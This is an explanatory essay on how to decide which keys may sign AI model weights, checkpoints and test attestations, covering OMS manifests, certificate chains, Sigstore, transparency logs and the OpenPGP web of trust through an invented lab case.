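# Deciding which keys may sign AI model weights, checkpoints and safety attestations

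## What a signature on a model proves and what it leaves undecided

A digital signature is a string of bytes computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Software companies have signed their programs for decades so that a computer can detect an altered or forged update before installing it. AI developers have begun to sign model weights (the numbers that training produces), checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and reports of how the model did on tests. Anything signed this way is an artefact, and the person or program that checks the signature and decides whether to accept the artefact is the verifier.

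Verifying a model's signature shows whether the holder of a particular key approved those exact bytes, but not whether that person had the right to approve them. Someone has to decide which keys may sign which artefacts. That could be the developer, the user, or the model hub (a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models).

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, gives 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people can check whether they have the same 100-gigabyte model by comparing 64 characters.

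A key pair consists of a private key, or signing key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner shares. To sign a file, the owner's software hashes it and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The verifier hashes the file again and runs a test on the new hash, the signature and the public key. The test passes only if the signature was made with the matching private key and the file has not changed since. In a sound scheme, nobody can work out the private key from the public key.

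*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and Souppaya) lists two benefits of signing: data integrity, which is proof that nobody modified the code, and source authentication, which identifies who signed it. Integrity follows from the mathematics of the signature. Source authentication requires more, because verifying a signature identifies a key, not a person. Anyone can make a key pair in a moment, without permission, and attach any name to it, just as anyone can sign a holiday card as "Santa Claus" (Moore, 2021, *Santa's signatures part 1*).

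### One signature for many files

A model is usually a folder containing the weights (often several large files), a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into units the model can process. A developer could sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users can then combine one version's tokenizer with another's weights, and every signature will be valid even though the developer never tested that combination. Signing the whole folder as one block prevents this, but the developer must then re-sign and redistribute everything after any small edit, and a user who needs one file must download them all.

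Attackers already exploit signatures that cover one file but not the files packaged with it. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes archives that the security firm Check Point found on GitHub. Nobody had broken into OpenAI or Anthropic, but each archive contained a genuine program signed by one of them and a malicious library that the program loaded when the victim ran it.

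The usual way to sign a model is to sign a list of its files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format for this in June 2025, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of the format as a manifest that lists every file in the model with its hash. One signature covers the entire list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the developer need not repackage the model.

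1. The tool hashes every file in the folder. According to the documentation of the reference library, Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, it uses SHA-256 unless the signer picks another function. It can also cut large files into pieces of one gigabyte and hash them in parallel, so that a 20-gigabyte weight file gives 20 entries. By default it skips the housekeeping files of git, the version-control program, and it stops with an error if it meets a symbolic link (a pointer to a file elsewhere).
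2. It writes the hashes into a manifest, in a standard format for claims about software called an in-toto statement.
3. It signs the manifest and puts manifest and signature into one envelope.
4. It adds whatever the verifier needs for the check: a bare public key, a chain of certificates, or the short-lived certificate and log entry that the signing service Sigstore supplies.

To verify a model, the tool checks the signature, extracts the manifest, hashes the files on the user's disk and compares those hashes with the ones in the manifest. In a worked example, Red Hat signs IBM's Granite 3.2 model, deletes its configuration file and checks again; the check fails with a signature mismatch. An added file also breaks the match, so the check would reveal a malicious library, like the one that went unnoticed in the Yoba archives, if someone added it to a signed model folder. OpenSSF advises repeating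 the check when a model reaches a hub, when someone picks it for deployment and when it becomes the input for another model.

The check has a small gap because the signer can tell the tool to ignore certain paths, and anything the manifest omits can change later without affecting the result. The library's documentation gives the example of omitting README.md, which contains instructions for human readers.

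### Three kinds of claim

The manifest supports only one claim, that these are the files the signer meant. Developers and their customers want others as well, about how a model came into being or how it behaves. A signed claim about an artefact is an attestation. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, sorts attestations about models into three kinds, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives each a fixed form, which in slightly shortened wording runs:

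- Integrity: model X has this hash, as attested by identity A.
- Provenance: process P made model X from inputs I, as attested by identity A.
- Property: model X has property Q, as attested by identity A. The property might be a score on a particular benchmark.

CoSAI says that signing a model does not by itself guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. A signed test score is still only the signer's claim. The signature keeps others from altering that claim unnoticed and makes it hard for the signer to disown.

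CoSAI advises users to decide whether they trust the signing identity, then check the signature, and believe the contents if it is valid. If the claim later turns out to be false, they can trust that identity less. This is generally sensible, but it treats trust in the signer as a single quantity, when a user needs to trust the signer for a particular kind of claim about a particular model. The operator of a training cluster is the best source on which data went in, but a poor source on how safe the resulting model is, particularly if the same company wants to sell it. Withdrawing trust afterwards also does little for a user if the first bad artefact they ran stole their passwords.

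### Validity and authorisation

Validity is the result of the mathematical test. Authorisation is the decision that a given key may sign a given artefact. With K for the public key, S for the signature, F for the file or manifest, and N for the name of the artefact that the verifier wants, the whole decision is:

accept(K, N, F, S) = valid(K, F, S) and authorised(K, N)

The validity test does not use the name N, so a signature can be valid even when the signed bytes are the wrong model. In practice the authorisation term depends on more than the name. The type of artefact, the verifier's intended use and the date may also matter. A key's scope is the set of names, types, uses and dates for which its signature counts.

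Signing software leaves the choice of expected signer to the user. The OMS library, Sigstore's *model_signing*, has a default configuration for hashing and for signing but none for verifying because, according to its documentation, "there are no sensible defaults". Sigstore's guide for end users explains that the verifier must name the identity it expects because, in many cases, anyone can open an account with an accepted identity provider and start signing. Without an expected identity, a check would show only that someone had signed.

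IBM publishes a rule for who may sign its Granite models. In *Signature verification*, it tells users to check that the signature was made under one particular IBM address and that IBM's own login service authenticated that address. IBM still describes the feature as experimental. The rule is about as simple as one can be, with a single identity for a family of models, and users have to learn it from a web page.

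### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model with public weights that finds and removes personal information in text. It appeared on Hugging Face as openai/privacy-filter. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which had a copy of OpenAI's description, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list while delivering a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. Hugging Face has since disabled the repository.

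HiddenLayer, the security firm that found the repository on May 7, describes it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). In less than 18 hours, the page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated, so the number of people the malware reached is unknown. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The copied text differed from the original only in telling users to run a script. In that script, the function that fetched the malicious command had a name that suggested a checksum test.

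Suppose the impostor had also signed the repository with OMS. The manifest would have listed the malicious script with its correct hash, and verification would have succeeded for a user who copied the expected identity from the fake page. That result would have been accurate, since the files were exactly the ones the impostor meant to distribute. If a user had instead required OpenAI's identity for anything labeled Privacy Filter, the check would have failed.

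That rule works only if the name N comes from what the user set out to get. A verifier that takes N from the page it is checking will always find that page's owner authorised. OpenSSF recommends that hubs control who may sign on behalf of an organisation, which would stop a stranger from signing as openai but not as Open-OSS, an account the stranger really owns. The case is also relevant to the practice of leaving README.md out of the manifest, because the instructions to the reader were the bait in this repository.

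### Northlake and its model Atlas

A small invented case makes it possible to compare ways of writing such rules. Northlake is an AI lab, and Atlas is its model. Three parties hold keys:

- Northlake's training service, an automated system, signs each checkpoint as the training run saves it.
- Three release officers sign the weights that go out to the public. A release needs the signatures of any two of them, an arrangement known as a threshold.
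- An outside evaluator tests Atlas and signs reports on the results.

Any rule about which keys may sign can be tested against four signatures. Each signature is valid and was made with a genuine key held by its usual owner.

| Signing key | Artefact | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training service | A checkpoint of Atlas | Accept |
| Training service | Atlas 1.0, offered as a public release | Reject |
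| Evaluator | A test report about Atlas 1.0 | Accept |
| Evaluator | Weights offered as Atlas | Reject |

A verifier that checks only whether signatures are valid accepts all four. A verifier with a plain list of trusted keys also accepts all four, because the training service and the evaluator both belong on the list. To reject the right two, a verifier needs a rule that specifies what each key may sign. *Santa's signatures part 3* (Moore, 2021) illustrates the same problem with a child who trusts several holiday characters but does not want the Easter Bunny signing Christmas cards.

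Both rejections serve a practical purpose. A training service signs checkpoints automatically, many times in a run, and each signature means that the run produced those weights. A release signature means that people looked at the finished model and decided to release it. If the training key could sign releases, anyone who took over one training server could publish an untested or altered Atlas in Northlake's name. The evaluator can vouch for Atlas's scores but has no authority to decide which weights count as Atlas.

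### What a rule has to withstand

A bulletin from the US standards agency, NIST (2018), lists private key theft, misplaced trust in keys and the signing of unauthorised code among the threats to code signing. For models, a rule about keys has to cover five situations.

Someone who steals a signing key can make valid signatures with it, so only scope (what the key may sign) and thresholds (how many keys must sign) limit what the thief can forge. The training key is enough to forge checkpoints, but forging a release requires the keys of two officers.

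An insider can tamper with a model without stealing a key. CoSAI warns that someone with access could do this between the end of training and publication, and recommends attestations at both points. At Northlake, one dishonest release officer cannot publish alone, but two can if they act together, and no rule about keys would make their signatures distinguishable from honest ones.

CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering the model is right for users who learned the developer's key somewhere else. Signing does not protect users who read the expected identity off the hub's own page, because whoever controls the hub, including an attacker who has taken it over, can replace the weights, the signature and the identity together.

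An impostor may publish under a name similar to the real publisher's, as Open-OSS did. Popularity doesn't help tell them apart, because it can be faked. In December 2026, TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reported on accounts that had traded about 340,000 GitHub stars among themselves.

Finally, someone may pass off an old version as a new one. *Modelstamp* (2026), which presents a tool for checking model files before a program loads them, demonstrates this problem with authentication codes that producer and verifier compute from a shared secret. Someone can replay a once-valid code later because nothing in it shows that it is recent. Public-key signatures have the same weakness. If Northlake finds a dangerous fault in Atlas 1.0 and releases 1.1, the officers' signatures on 1.0 remain valid, and they come from the right keys for the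 right type of artefact. To catch the swap, the verifier needs a version number or an expiry date inside what the officers signed, and some way of knowing which version is current. IBM's command for verifying Granite doesn't specify an expected model name or version, so it would accept an older Granite model in a folder with the newer one's name, as long as the same IBM address had signed it.

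## Certificate hierarchies, from company roots to short-lived certificates

A certificate hierarchy lets a developer change its signing keys without sending every user a new list of keys to accept. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name or a permission, and a certificate authority is a body whose key signs such statements. The verifier accepts one key in advance, called the trust anchor or root, and accepts other keys because a chain of certificates connects them to it. If the developer instead published a list of the only keys to accept, every user would need a new version before the next release whenever a release officer left or a server got a new key.

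According to Red Hat, OMS, the format for signing a model's list of files, supports four methods: a bare key, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a certificate authority, and Sigstore. Sigstore also has a certificate authority, but its certificates last minutes, while a company's usually last months or years.

### The case for a single root

Suppose Northlake keeps a root key in a safe and publishes the matching certificate once. When a release officer leaves, the company certifies the successor's key. Someone who installed the root two years ago can check the successor's signature immediately, because the new certificate travels in the same file as the signature.

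The work of certifying can also be divided. *On Certificate Management in Named Data Networking* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) discusses a proposed internet design in which every data packet is signed. In its example, a professor certified by her university wants a small device to publish measurements for her students. If the university certifies every such device itself, its key is in constant use, and changing that key may mean reissuing certificates to the whole campus. If she copies her own key onto the device, anyone who steals the device can sign as her. She avoids both problems by certifying the device herself, under a name below her own. Similarly, the team that runs Northlake's training cluster could certify its own servers without using the root key.

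A hierarchy also makes it clear who is responsible. Every certificate carries its issuer's name and signature, so after a bad release Northlake can trace the officer's certificate to the team that issued it.

Many companies already have a root, staff who maintain it, and hardware that lets software use a key without being able to copy it. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group behind the OMS format, explains in a 2026 OpenSSF podcast that OMS has worked with such hardware since version 1.1, released around October 2025. The root signs only a few certificates, so it can stay offline most of the time.

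### Checking a chain

Nearly all certificate software uses the X.509 format. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, 2008) defines the internet's version of it and the procedure for checking a certificate chain, known as path validation.

Northlake's root certifies three intermediate authorities, one each for training, release and evaluation. The release intermediate certifies the three officers. If an officer called Ada signs weights, the chain contains two certificates, the intermediate's and Ada's, since the procedure doesn't count the root.

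1. The verifier starts with the root's name and public key, which it obtained beforehand by some trustworthy route.
2. It checks that the root's key signed the intermediate's certificate, that the issuer's name matches, that the current date falls within the certificate's validity period, and that nobody has revoked the certificate.
3. Because another certificate follows, it checks that the intermediate may issue certificates at all. It also records any limits that apply further down the chain.
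4. It takes the intermediate's public key and repeats the checks on Ada's certificate, applying the limits from step 3.
5. If everything passes, the verifier has a public key that belongs to Ada, and it uses that key to check the signature on the manifest.

Each authority's certificate in a chain can narrow the set of permitted names but not widen it. If P is the set permitted so far and C is the set that the next authority's certificate permits, the new set is P ∩ C. Excluded names are combined by union, and a name that is both permitted and excluded is excluded. In Cooper's example, an authority limited to example.com certifies another that is limited to foo.example.com, and only foo.example.com remains permitted. If the second certificate permits example.net instead, no names remain permitted.

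Several fields limit what a key may do:

| Field | What it limits | Northlake's setting |
|---|---|---|
| CA flag | Whether the key may sign certificates | On for the intermediates, off for Ada |
| Path length | How many further intermediates may follow | Zero for each intermediate |
| Key usage | The basic operation, such as signing data or signing certificates | Certificates for the intermediates, data for Ada |
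| Extended key usage | The purpose, such as code signing or email | "Release signing" for Ada, a purpose Northlake defines |
| Name constraints | The names in certificates lower down | The release branch of Northlake's staff directory |
| Certificate policies | Labels that must agree along the chain | "Release" for the release intermediate and Ada |
| Validity dates | When the certificate counts | Five years for the intermediates, one for Ada |

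If Ada tries to certify a friend's key, the chain grows to three certificates and validation fails at Ada's certificate because its CA flag is off. Even if someone at Northlake had turned the flag on by mistake, the path length of zero would still make the friend's certificate fail validation.

An issuer can mark most of these fields as critical. Software must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognise a critical field, but it may ignore other fields it doesn't recognise.

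### The four test signatures

Path validation produces a name and a key. It doesn't take the artefact as input, so a verifier that stops there accepts all four test signatures from the previous section. These include the training service's signature on a supposed public release and the evaluator's signature on weights, because both signers have valid chains to Northlake's root.

In OpenSSF's published examples for models, a user who checks a Sigstore signature has to supply the signer's expected identity, while a user who checks an ordinary certificate supplies only the root. The format doesn't force this difference. Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* shows commands for cosign, its general signing tool, that let a user supply a private certificate chain and still name the expected signer.

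NVIDIA, the chip maker, is the largest published case. It has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA signes each version just before publication. The user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a command that takes only those three things. The command is easy to use but, like IBM's for Granite, doesn't specify which model the user expects, so one NVIDIA model could pass as another. The certificate comes from the same NGC service as the models, so a first-time user has no independent check on the service itself. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with Llama 3.1, which Meta made. The signature on it shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not whether Meta approved them.

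Northlake can improve on this by requiring certificates to state a purpose. A verifier checking a public release requires a certificate for release signing, and one checking a test report requires a certificate for evaluation. The verifiers then reject the training service's signature on Atlas 1.0 and the evaluator's signature on the weights, and accept the two proper signatures. Cooper allows any organisation to define such purposes and lets applications require them.

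This works until someone takes over the training intermediate. In the standard procedure, the purpose marked on an intermediate's certificate does not limit the certificates it issues, so the intruder could issue one marked for release signing, and a verifier that checked only the purpose would accept it. Certificate policies prevent this because their labels do limit certificates further down the chain. Northlake's root gives the "release" label only to the release intermediate, and the verifier requires that label. If the training intermediate puts "release" on a certificate it issues, validation fails because the intermediate's own certificate lacks the label.

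Using a different trust anchor for each job achieves the same result more simply. Cooper permits a verifier to start from any authority, so a user who only wants releases could install the release intermediate and ignore the root. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, needs a special setting for this because by default it accepts only a root that signed its own certificate. Northlake could instead publish three separate roots, but users would then have to install and keep track of three anchors.

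None of these fields can express Northlake's rule that two officers must sign, because path validation checks one chain at a time. The verifier could check two signatures and confirm that the certificates belong to different officers. Or Northlake could keep a single release key in hardware that works only when two officers approve. The second option is easier for users, who see one ordinary signature, but they have to trust Northlake's claim that two officers approved it.

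### Why name limits stop short of the model

Northlake may later build a second model, Borealis, with its own release officers. Their certificates would also carry the release purpose and label, so these officers could sign weights as Atlas. Name constraints would not prevent this, because they limit only the names of the people and machines that hold certificates. An artefact has no certificate, so its name isn't checked.

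Northlake could try to put the model's name into the signer's certificate. The standard defines constraints for directory names, email addresses, domain names, numerical network addresses and URIs (the general form of a web address). A URI could hold the model's name, with northlake.example/atlas in Ada's certificate and northlake.example/borealis in a Borealis officer's, but a URI constraint covers only the host, the part before the slash. An intermediate allowed to use one of these names may therefore use the other as well.

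If each model has its own host, such as atlas.northlake.example, a URI constraint can distinguish between models. Northlake still has to add two rules to the verifier. The first checks that the host in the certificate matches the model the user wants. The second requires every signer's certificate to contain a URI. URI constraints have no effect on certificates without one, so without this rule an intermediate restricted to the Atlas host could certify a signer by email address alone.

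Northlake could also define a field that lists model names. Existing software will reject the certificates if the field is marked critical, and may ignore the limit if it isn't. Cooper expressly allows applications to add requirements to path validation, but a custom rule protects only users whose software includes it.

### Sigstore

Long-lived keys are a burden whatever their certificates contain, because someone has to store them for years, notice any leak and tell every user about it. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces the stored key with a login. *Sigstore*, the paper by Torres-Arias that introduced the service, already reported more than 2.2 million signatures.

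Fulcio is its certificate authority and Rekor its log of signatures. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* and Sigstore's *Threat Model* together give the sequence, which for Ada runs:

1. Her signing program makes a fresh key pair in memory.
2. She logs in with an identity provider, a service such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub that manages accounts. The provider returns a token, a short signed message containing its own name, her email address and an expiry time.
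3. The program sends Fulcio the token, the new public key, and a signature over the account name in the token. That signature shows that the program holds the matching private key.
4. Fulcio downloads the provider's public keys and checks the token, then checks the signature.
5. Fulcio prepares an X.509 certificate with Ada's address as the name and the provider in a separate field. It sends a preliminary version to a public log of certificates, which returns a signed promise to include it. Fulcio adds the promise and signs the final certificate.
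6. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, which returns a signed record of the time.

The private key is never written to disk and is gone when the program ends, so a thief who copied the data on Ada's laptop the next day would not find the key. The certificate expires after 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.

An automated system such as Northlake's training service can follow the same steps without a person. If it runs on GitHub, the token identifies the repository, the workflow file (the script that GitHub ran) and the branch. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* explains that these details become the name in the certificate. They identify a signer more precisely than an email address, which is the same for everything its owner signs.

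When a user downloads the model months later, the signing certificate has expired, and ordinary path validation would reject it. Cooper's standard allows software to validate a chain as of a past moment, and Sigstore uses the signed time as that moment. It accepts the signature if Ada made it during the 10 minutes when the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that in Rekor v2, the newer version of the log, a separate timestamp service supplies the time. The public service still defaults to the older version because the newer one would break some existing programs, according to Sigstore's *rekor evolution*.

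### How a transparency log works

Fulcio's list of certificates and Rekor are both transparency logs, public records that anyone can read and that are meant only to be added to. Each log is structured as a Merkle tree, so any attempt by the operator to delete or alter an entry can be detected.

The log hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains at the top. Altering any entry changes the top hash. To show that entry 3 is in a log of eight, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The verifier combines these with its own hash of entry 3 and compares the result with the top hash that the operator signed. This proof needs about log₂ n hashes for a log of n entries, so a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

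An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to Ada and the other to her users. People who run monitors therefore compare the top hashes they have received.

A public log can reveal information about a company's unreleased work. Each Rekor entry contains the artefact's hash, the signature and the signer's certificate. Northlake's competitors could use these entries to count its checkpoints and see when a training run began, though they would learn nothing about the weights. Northlake could run a private Sigstore service for checkpoints and use the public one for releases, but fewer outsiders would watch the private log.

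### What the verifier has to supply

To specify whose Sigstore signature they expect, users have to name the Sigstore service that issued the certificate, the provider that handled the login and the account that logged in, according to Sigstore's guide for end users.

The command that IBM publishes for Granite sets `--identity` to Granite.Preview@ibm.com and `--identity_provider` to IBM's own login server. The provider matters because Fulcio also accepts email identities through Google, Microsoft and GitHub. Without `--identity_provider`, the rule would depend on each of those companies to keep strangers from logging in under the IBM address.

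Some Sigstore tools make it awkward to leave the identity out. In documentation for Sigstore's Go library distributed by Debian, the option for this is called `WithoutIdentitiesUnsafe`.

When the OMS signing tool reached version 1.0 in 2025, its developers recommended in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* that every machine-learning pipeline use Sigstore by default. Maruseac favours it, in the 2026 podcast, because signers no longer have to look after keys or deal with leaks and revocation. He calls support for traditional certificates a stopgap for organisations that don't yet use Sigstore or don't want to change their signing system while they add models to it. NVIDIA now uses its own certificate for NGC models, but its AICR project signs attestations through Sigstore by default, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*.

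The recommendation concerns the handling of keys and doesn't settle who may sign what. As Sigstore's *Threat Model* acknowledges, the user needs a separate policy for that. For Northlake, it might be:

| Artefact wanted | Account required | Provider required |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint of Atlas | The training workflow, on the main branch | GitHub |
| Public release of Atlas | Any two of the three release officers | Northlake's login server |
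| Test report on Atlas | The evaluator's signing account | The evaluator's login server |

This policy handles all four test signatures correctly. With one more row, it can also separate Borealis from Atlas, which X.509 fields could do only with custom rules. The policy is only as precise as its account names. Sigstore's guide shows a pattern that accepts any workflow in a given repository. If Northlake kept its training and release workflows in one repository, a pattern like that would let the training workflow sign releases.

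Users also need a source for the policy. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises projects to publish the signer's identity in a place that only trusted people can edit. It cites a table in which the Python Software Foundation lists each signed release of the standard Python program with the release manager's email address and login provider. The table is a complete authorisation rule because it specifies a signer for each artefact name, although users have to look up the right row themselves.

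### An authority that certifies the wrong name

In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a certificate for Google's domains. Someone then used it to intercept Gmail users' traffic in Iran. Path validation succeeded because browsers accepted DigiNotar's root, the chain was intact and no constraint limited DigiNotar to its own customers' domains. Chrome still warned users, because it contained a short list of the authorities that could certify Google's sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's root, and the company was bankrupt by September.

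Any authority on a shared list can do the same unless something limits the names it may certify. Zhang and colleagues add that browser makers choose the list without consulting users, and that even a correct certificate may be weak evidence that its holder is trustworthy. A phishing site can get one if it controls a domain name.

Model developers can avoid the shared list. A program that checks Northlake's releases needs only Northlake's root, so a break-in at an unrelated authority does not affect it. The problem returns if a user puts the roots of 20 developers in one list, because any of the 20 could then certify a signer called Northlake. The user's software has to tie each root to its owner's names, as Chrome did for Google's names.

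Fulcio has as much reach as DigiNotar had, so an intruder who controlled it could issue a certificate for any account at any provider, and users' software would accept it. Sigstore has two safeguards that were missing in 2011. Its programs reject a certificate without proof that it was submitted to the public log, so a false one leaves a trace. Its root also consists of five keys held by people at different organisations, three of whom can together replace Fulcio's key. An organisation that finds these safeguards insufficient can run its own Fulcio, but then has to protect it.

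### Misuse that nobody notices

An insider who can log in as a release officer gets a genuine certificate, and the log accepts the entry like any other. The announcement of the OMS tool's first version therefore makes too strong a claim when it states that the log keeps a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), from Trail of Bits, a security firm that works on Sigstore's monitoring program, explains that a log's strength is that people can watch it for unexpected entries, and that much of the benefit is lost if nobody does.

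Account owners are responsible for watching for log entries that use their identity. Sigstore's *Security model* notes that Fulcio does not monitor its own log. The monitoring program, rekor-monitor, can run as a scheduled job on GitHub and alert a developer when a new entry uses the developer's identity. When Trail of Bits wrote in December 2025, no hosted service sent such alerts to anyone who signed up.

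A monitor helps more when an account signs rarely. Northlake's release officers might sign a few times a year, so one unexpected entry would stand out. The training service signs all day, so the entry for a forged checkpoint would look like the rest unless the monitor compared every entry with the cluster's own records.

An alert also comes only after the signature exists. The fake Privacy Filter page gathered its downloads in less than a day, so a developer who checked the log once a day could be too late. Users who can wait can partly protect themselves by leaving a new release alone for two days after its log entry, which gives Northlake time to see the entry and warn them. The delay matters little for model weights, which users seldom need on the day of release.

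### The login provider as part of the root

Fulcio treats a valid token as sufficient proof of identity, so anyone who takes over Ada's account can sign as Ada, and an attacker who controls the provider can sign as any of its users. Sigstore's *Threat Model* lists both as ways to get arbitrary software accepted. Tokens stolen from automated systems raise the same problem. *Threat Model* recommends two-factor login for every account that signs, but OpenID Connect, the login protocol Sigstore relies on, has no way to check that an account uses it.

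A company can limit the exposure by requiring its own login provider, as IBM does. The chain of trust then includes the administrators of the company's login server instead of Google or GitHub. This is reasonable for IBM, whose login server presumably already protects many valuable assets. A small lab may be safer relying on a large provider's security staff than running its own login server.

The login provider also weakens rules that require several signers. If all three of Northlake's release officers log in through one server, an intruder on that server can create tokens for two of them and satisfy the two-officer rule alone. Northlake could require one signature through Sigstore and a second from a hardware-held key under its private root, so that an intruder would need control of both the login server and the hardware to forge a release. The OMS commands in OpenSSF's examples take one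 signature file at a time, so Northlake would have to give users a script that checks both signatures and confirms that the signers are different people.

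## The web of trust, in which key holders vouch for one another

In the web of trust, key holders check each other's identity and sign each other's keys, and a verifier accepts a stranger's key if enough people she already relies on have signed it. Company roots and Sigstore instead rely on a central authority, which can certify the wrong name, as DigiNotar did. The idea of the web of trust comes from PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann wrote in the early 1990s. OpenPGP is the open standard based on PGP, and GnuPG, or GPG, is a free program that implements it.

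### The case for vouching

A web of trust has no key that everyone accepts. *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Walfield, 2022) describes the intended users as grass-roots activists who are not always willing to trust a central authority. Each user chooses which keys to trust at the start and can keep that choice private. To get a user to accept a false key, an attacker has to deceive or corrupt people that user relies on, perhaps without knowing who they are, and may have to start again for the next user. A government has no single company it can order to certify a false key.

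Supporters also argue that personal acquaintance is good evidence. Hansen, who maintains GnuPG's FAQ, gives an example. He and his friend John Hawley have met and checked each other's keys, and Hawley has done the same with H. Peter Anvin. If a public server lists several keys under Anvin's name, Hansen can pick the one Hawley signed. Hawley knows more about Anvin than a certificate authority that has only checked that someone controls an email address.

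By contrast, everyone who uses Sigstore depends on the same few login providers, which LWN lists among Sigstore's drawbacks. For AI models, this matters most to outside evaluators, because two of the providers, Google and Microsoft, also sell AI models. An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome report on one of those models may not want its maker to control the account she signs with.

### Genuine keys and reliable introducers

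OpenPGP software separates validity from owner trust. Validity is the belief that a key belongs to the person named on it, which differs from the meaning of "valid" in "valid signature". Owner trust is the belief that this person checks carefully before signing other people's keys. You can be certain that a key belongs to someone without trusting them to vouch for others.

A signature by which one key holder vouches for another's key and name is a certification. GnuPG's handbook gives the classic rule for combining certifications. The user assigns each key's owner one of four levels: unknown, none, marginal or full. A key K is then valid if she signed it herself, or if it meets both of these conditions:

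- One fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people have signed K, using keys that are themselves valid.
- The path of signatures from K back to the user's own key is at most five steps long.

Suppose Ines, who runs computer security at a hospital, wants to read a test report on Atlas by Farah, a new evaluator she has never met. Ines knows three established evaluators, Bo, Chen and Dana, and has checked and signed their keys. What happens to Farah's key depends on who has signed it and on how Ines has rated them:

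| Who signed Farah's key | Ines's trust in each | Farah's key |
|---|---|---|
| Bo and Chen | Marginal | Not accepted |
| Bo, Chen and Dana | Marginal | Accepted |
| Bo alone | Full | Accepted |
| Bo, Chen and Dana | Unknown | Not accepted |

If Farah then signs her colleague Gus's key, Ines's software will not accept it based on Farah's signature, because Ines can accept Farah's key without trusting her to check other people's keys carefully. If Ines decides to trust Farah fully, Gus's key becomes valid at three steps from Ines's own. The chain could continue for two more people before reaching the limit of five.

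Three marginal signers give more assurance than one only if their mistakes are independent. If each evaluator vouches for an impostor one time in 20, and they err independently, all three will do so one time in 8,000. If all three looked at the same forged passport, the figure is close to one in 20. One person can also hold many keys and, if the user gives them all marginal trust, meet any required number of signers alone, according to Daniel Kahn Gillmor, an OpenPGP developer quoted in *How to find and verify a trust path* (Jägenstedt, 2013).

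Walfield rejects treating trust as a probability. He argues that people are bad at estimating probabilities, and that adversaries lie when it benefits them rather than making random mistakes. His program, Sequoia, treats trust as an amount of evidence that flows through the network. Each certification carries an amount, where 120 means full conviction and partial conviction is usually 60. A path carries the smallest amount along it, and the amounts from separate paths are added together. A key needs a total of 120 to be accepted.

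If Ines gives Bo and Chen 60 each and both vouch fully for Farah, the two paths add up to 120 and Farah's key passes. If Ines instead knows Bo and Chen only through Dana, to whom she has given 60, both paths run through the link from Ines to Dana. That link can carry only 60 in total, so Farah's key fails. This method improves on counting signatures, but it catches only dependence that is visible in the network and would miss, for example, that Bo and Chen looked at the same passport.

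### Limits on whom a person may vouch for

OpenPGP has a little-known way to limit this kind of trust, called a trust signature. It certifies a key and also makes the key's owner an introducer, someone whose certifications count for the signer. Trust signatures have three settings, which the current standard, RFC 9580, keeps from its predecessor.

The first setting is depth. At depth 0 the signature is an ordinary certification. At depth 1 the key's owner may also vouch for others, and at depth 2 she may also appoint introducers of depth 1. If an introducer grants more depth than she may, Walfield's software reduces the grant to the most she may give and keeps the rest of the path. The second setting is the amount of trust, from 0 to 255. The third is a regular expression, a pattern that the name on the final key must match.

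Ines could use all three for Northlake. She signs the key of Northlake's security desk with depth 1, amount 120 and this pattern:

`<[^>]+[@.]northlake\.example>$`

Ines's software now accepts the desk's certification of Ada's key because Ada's address ends in northlake.example. It ignores the desk's certification of keys for anyone who claims to work at Google. Ines has built a small certificate authority that only she relies on, limited to names at its own company.

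A name in OpenPGP usually contains a display name, which the key's owner writes, and an email address. The mailing-list exchange *Possible ambiguity in description of regular expressions* (2021) warns that a loose pattern can match text an impostor has put in the display name. The pattern above avoids this by requiring the company's domain at the end, inside the angle brackets that enclose the address.

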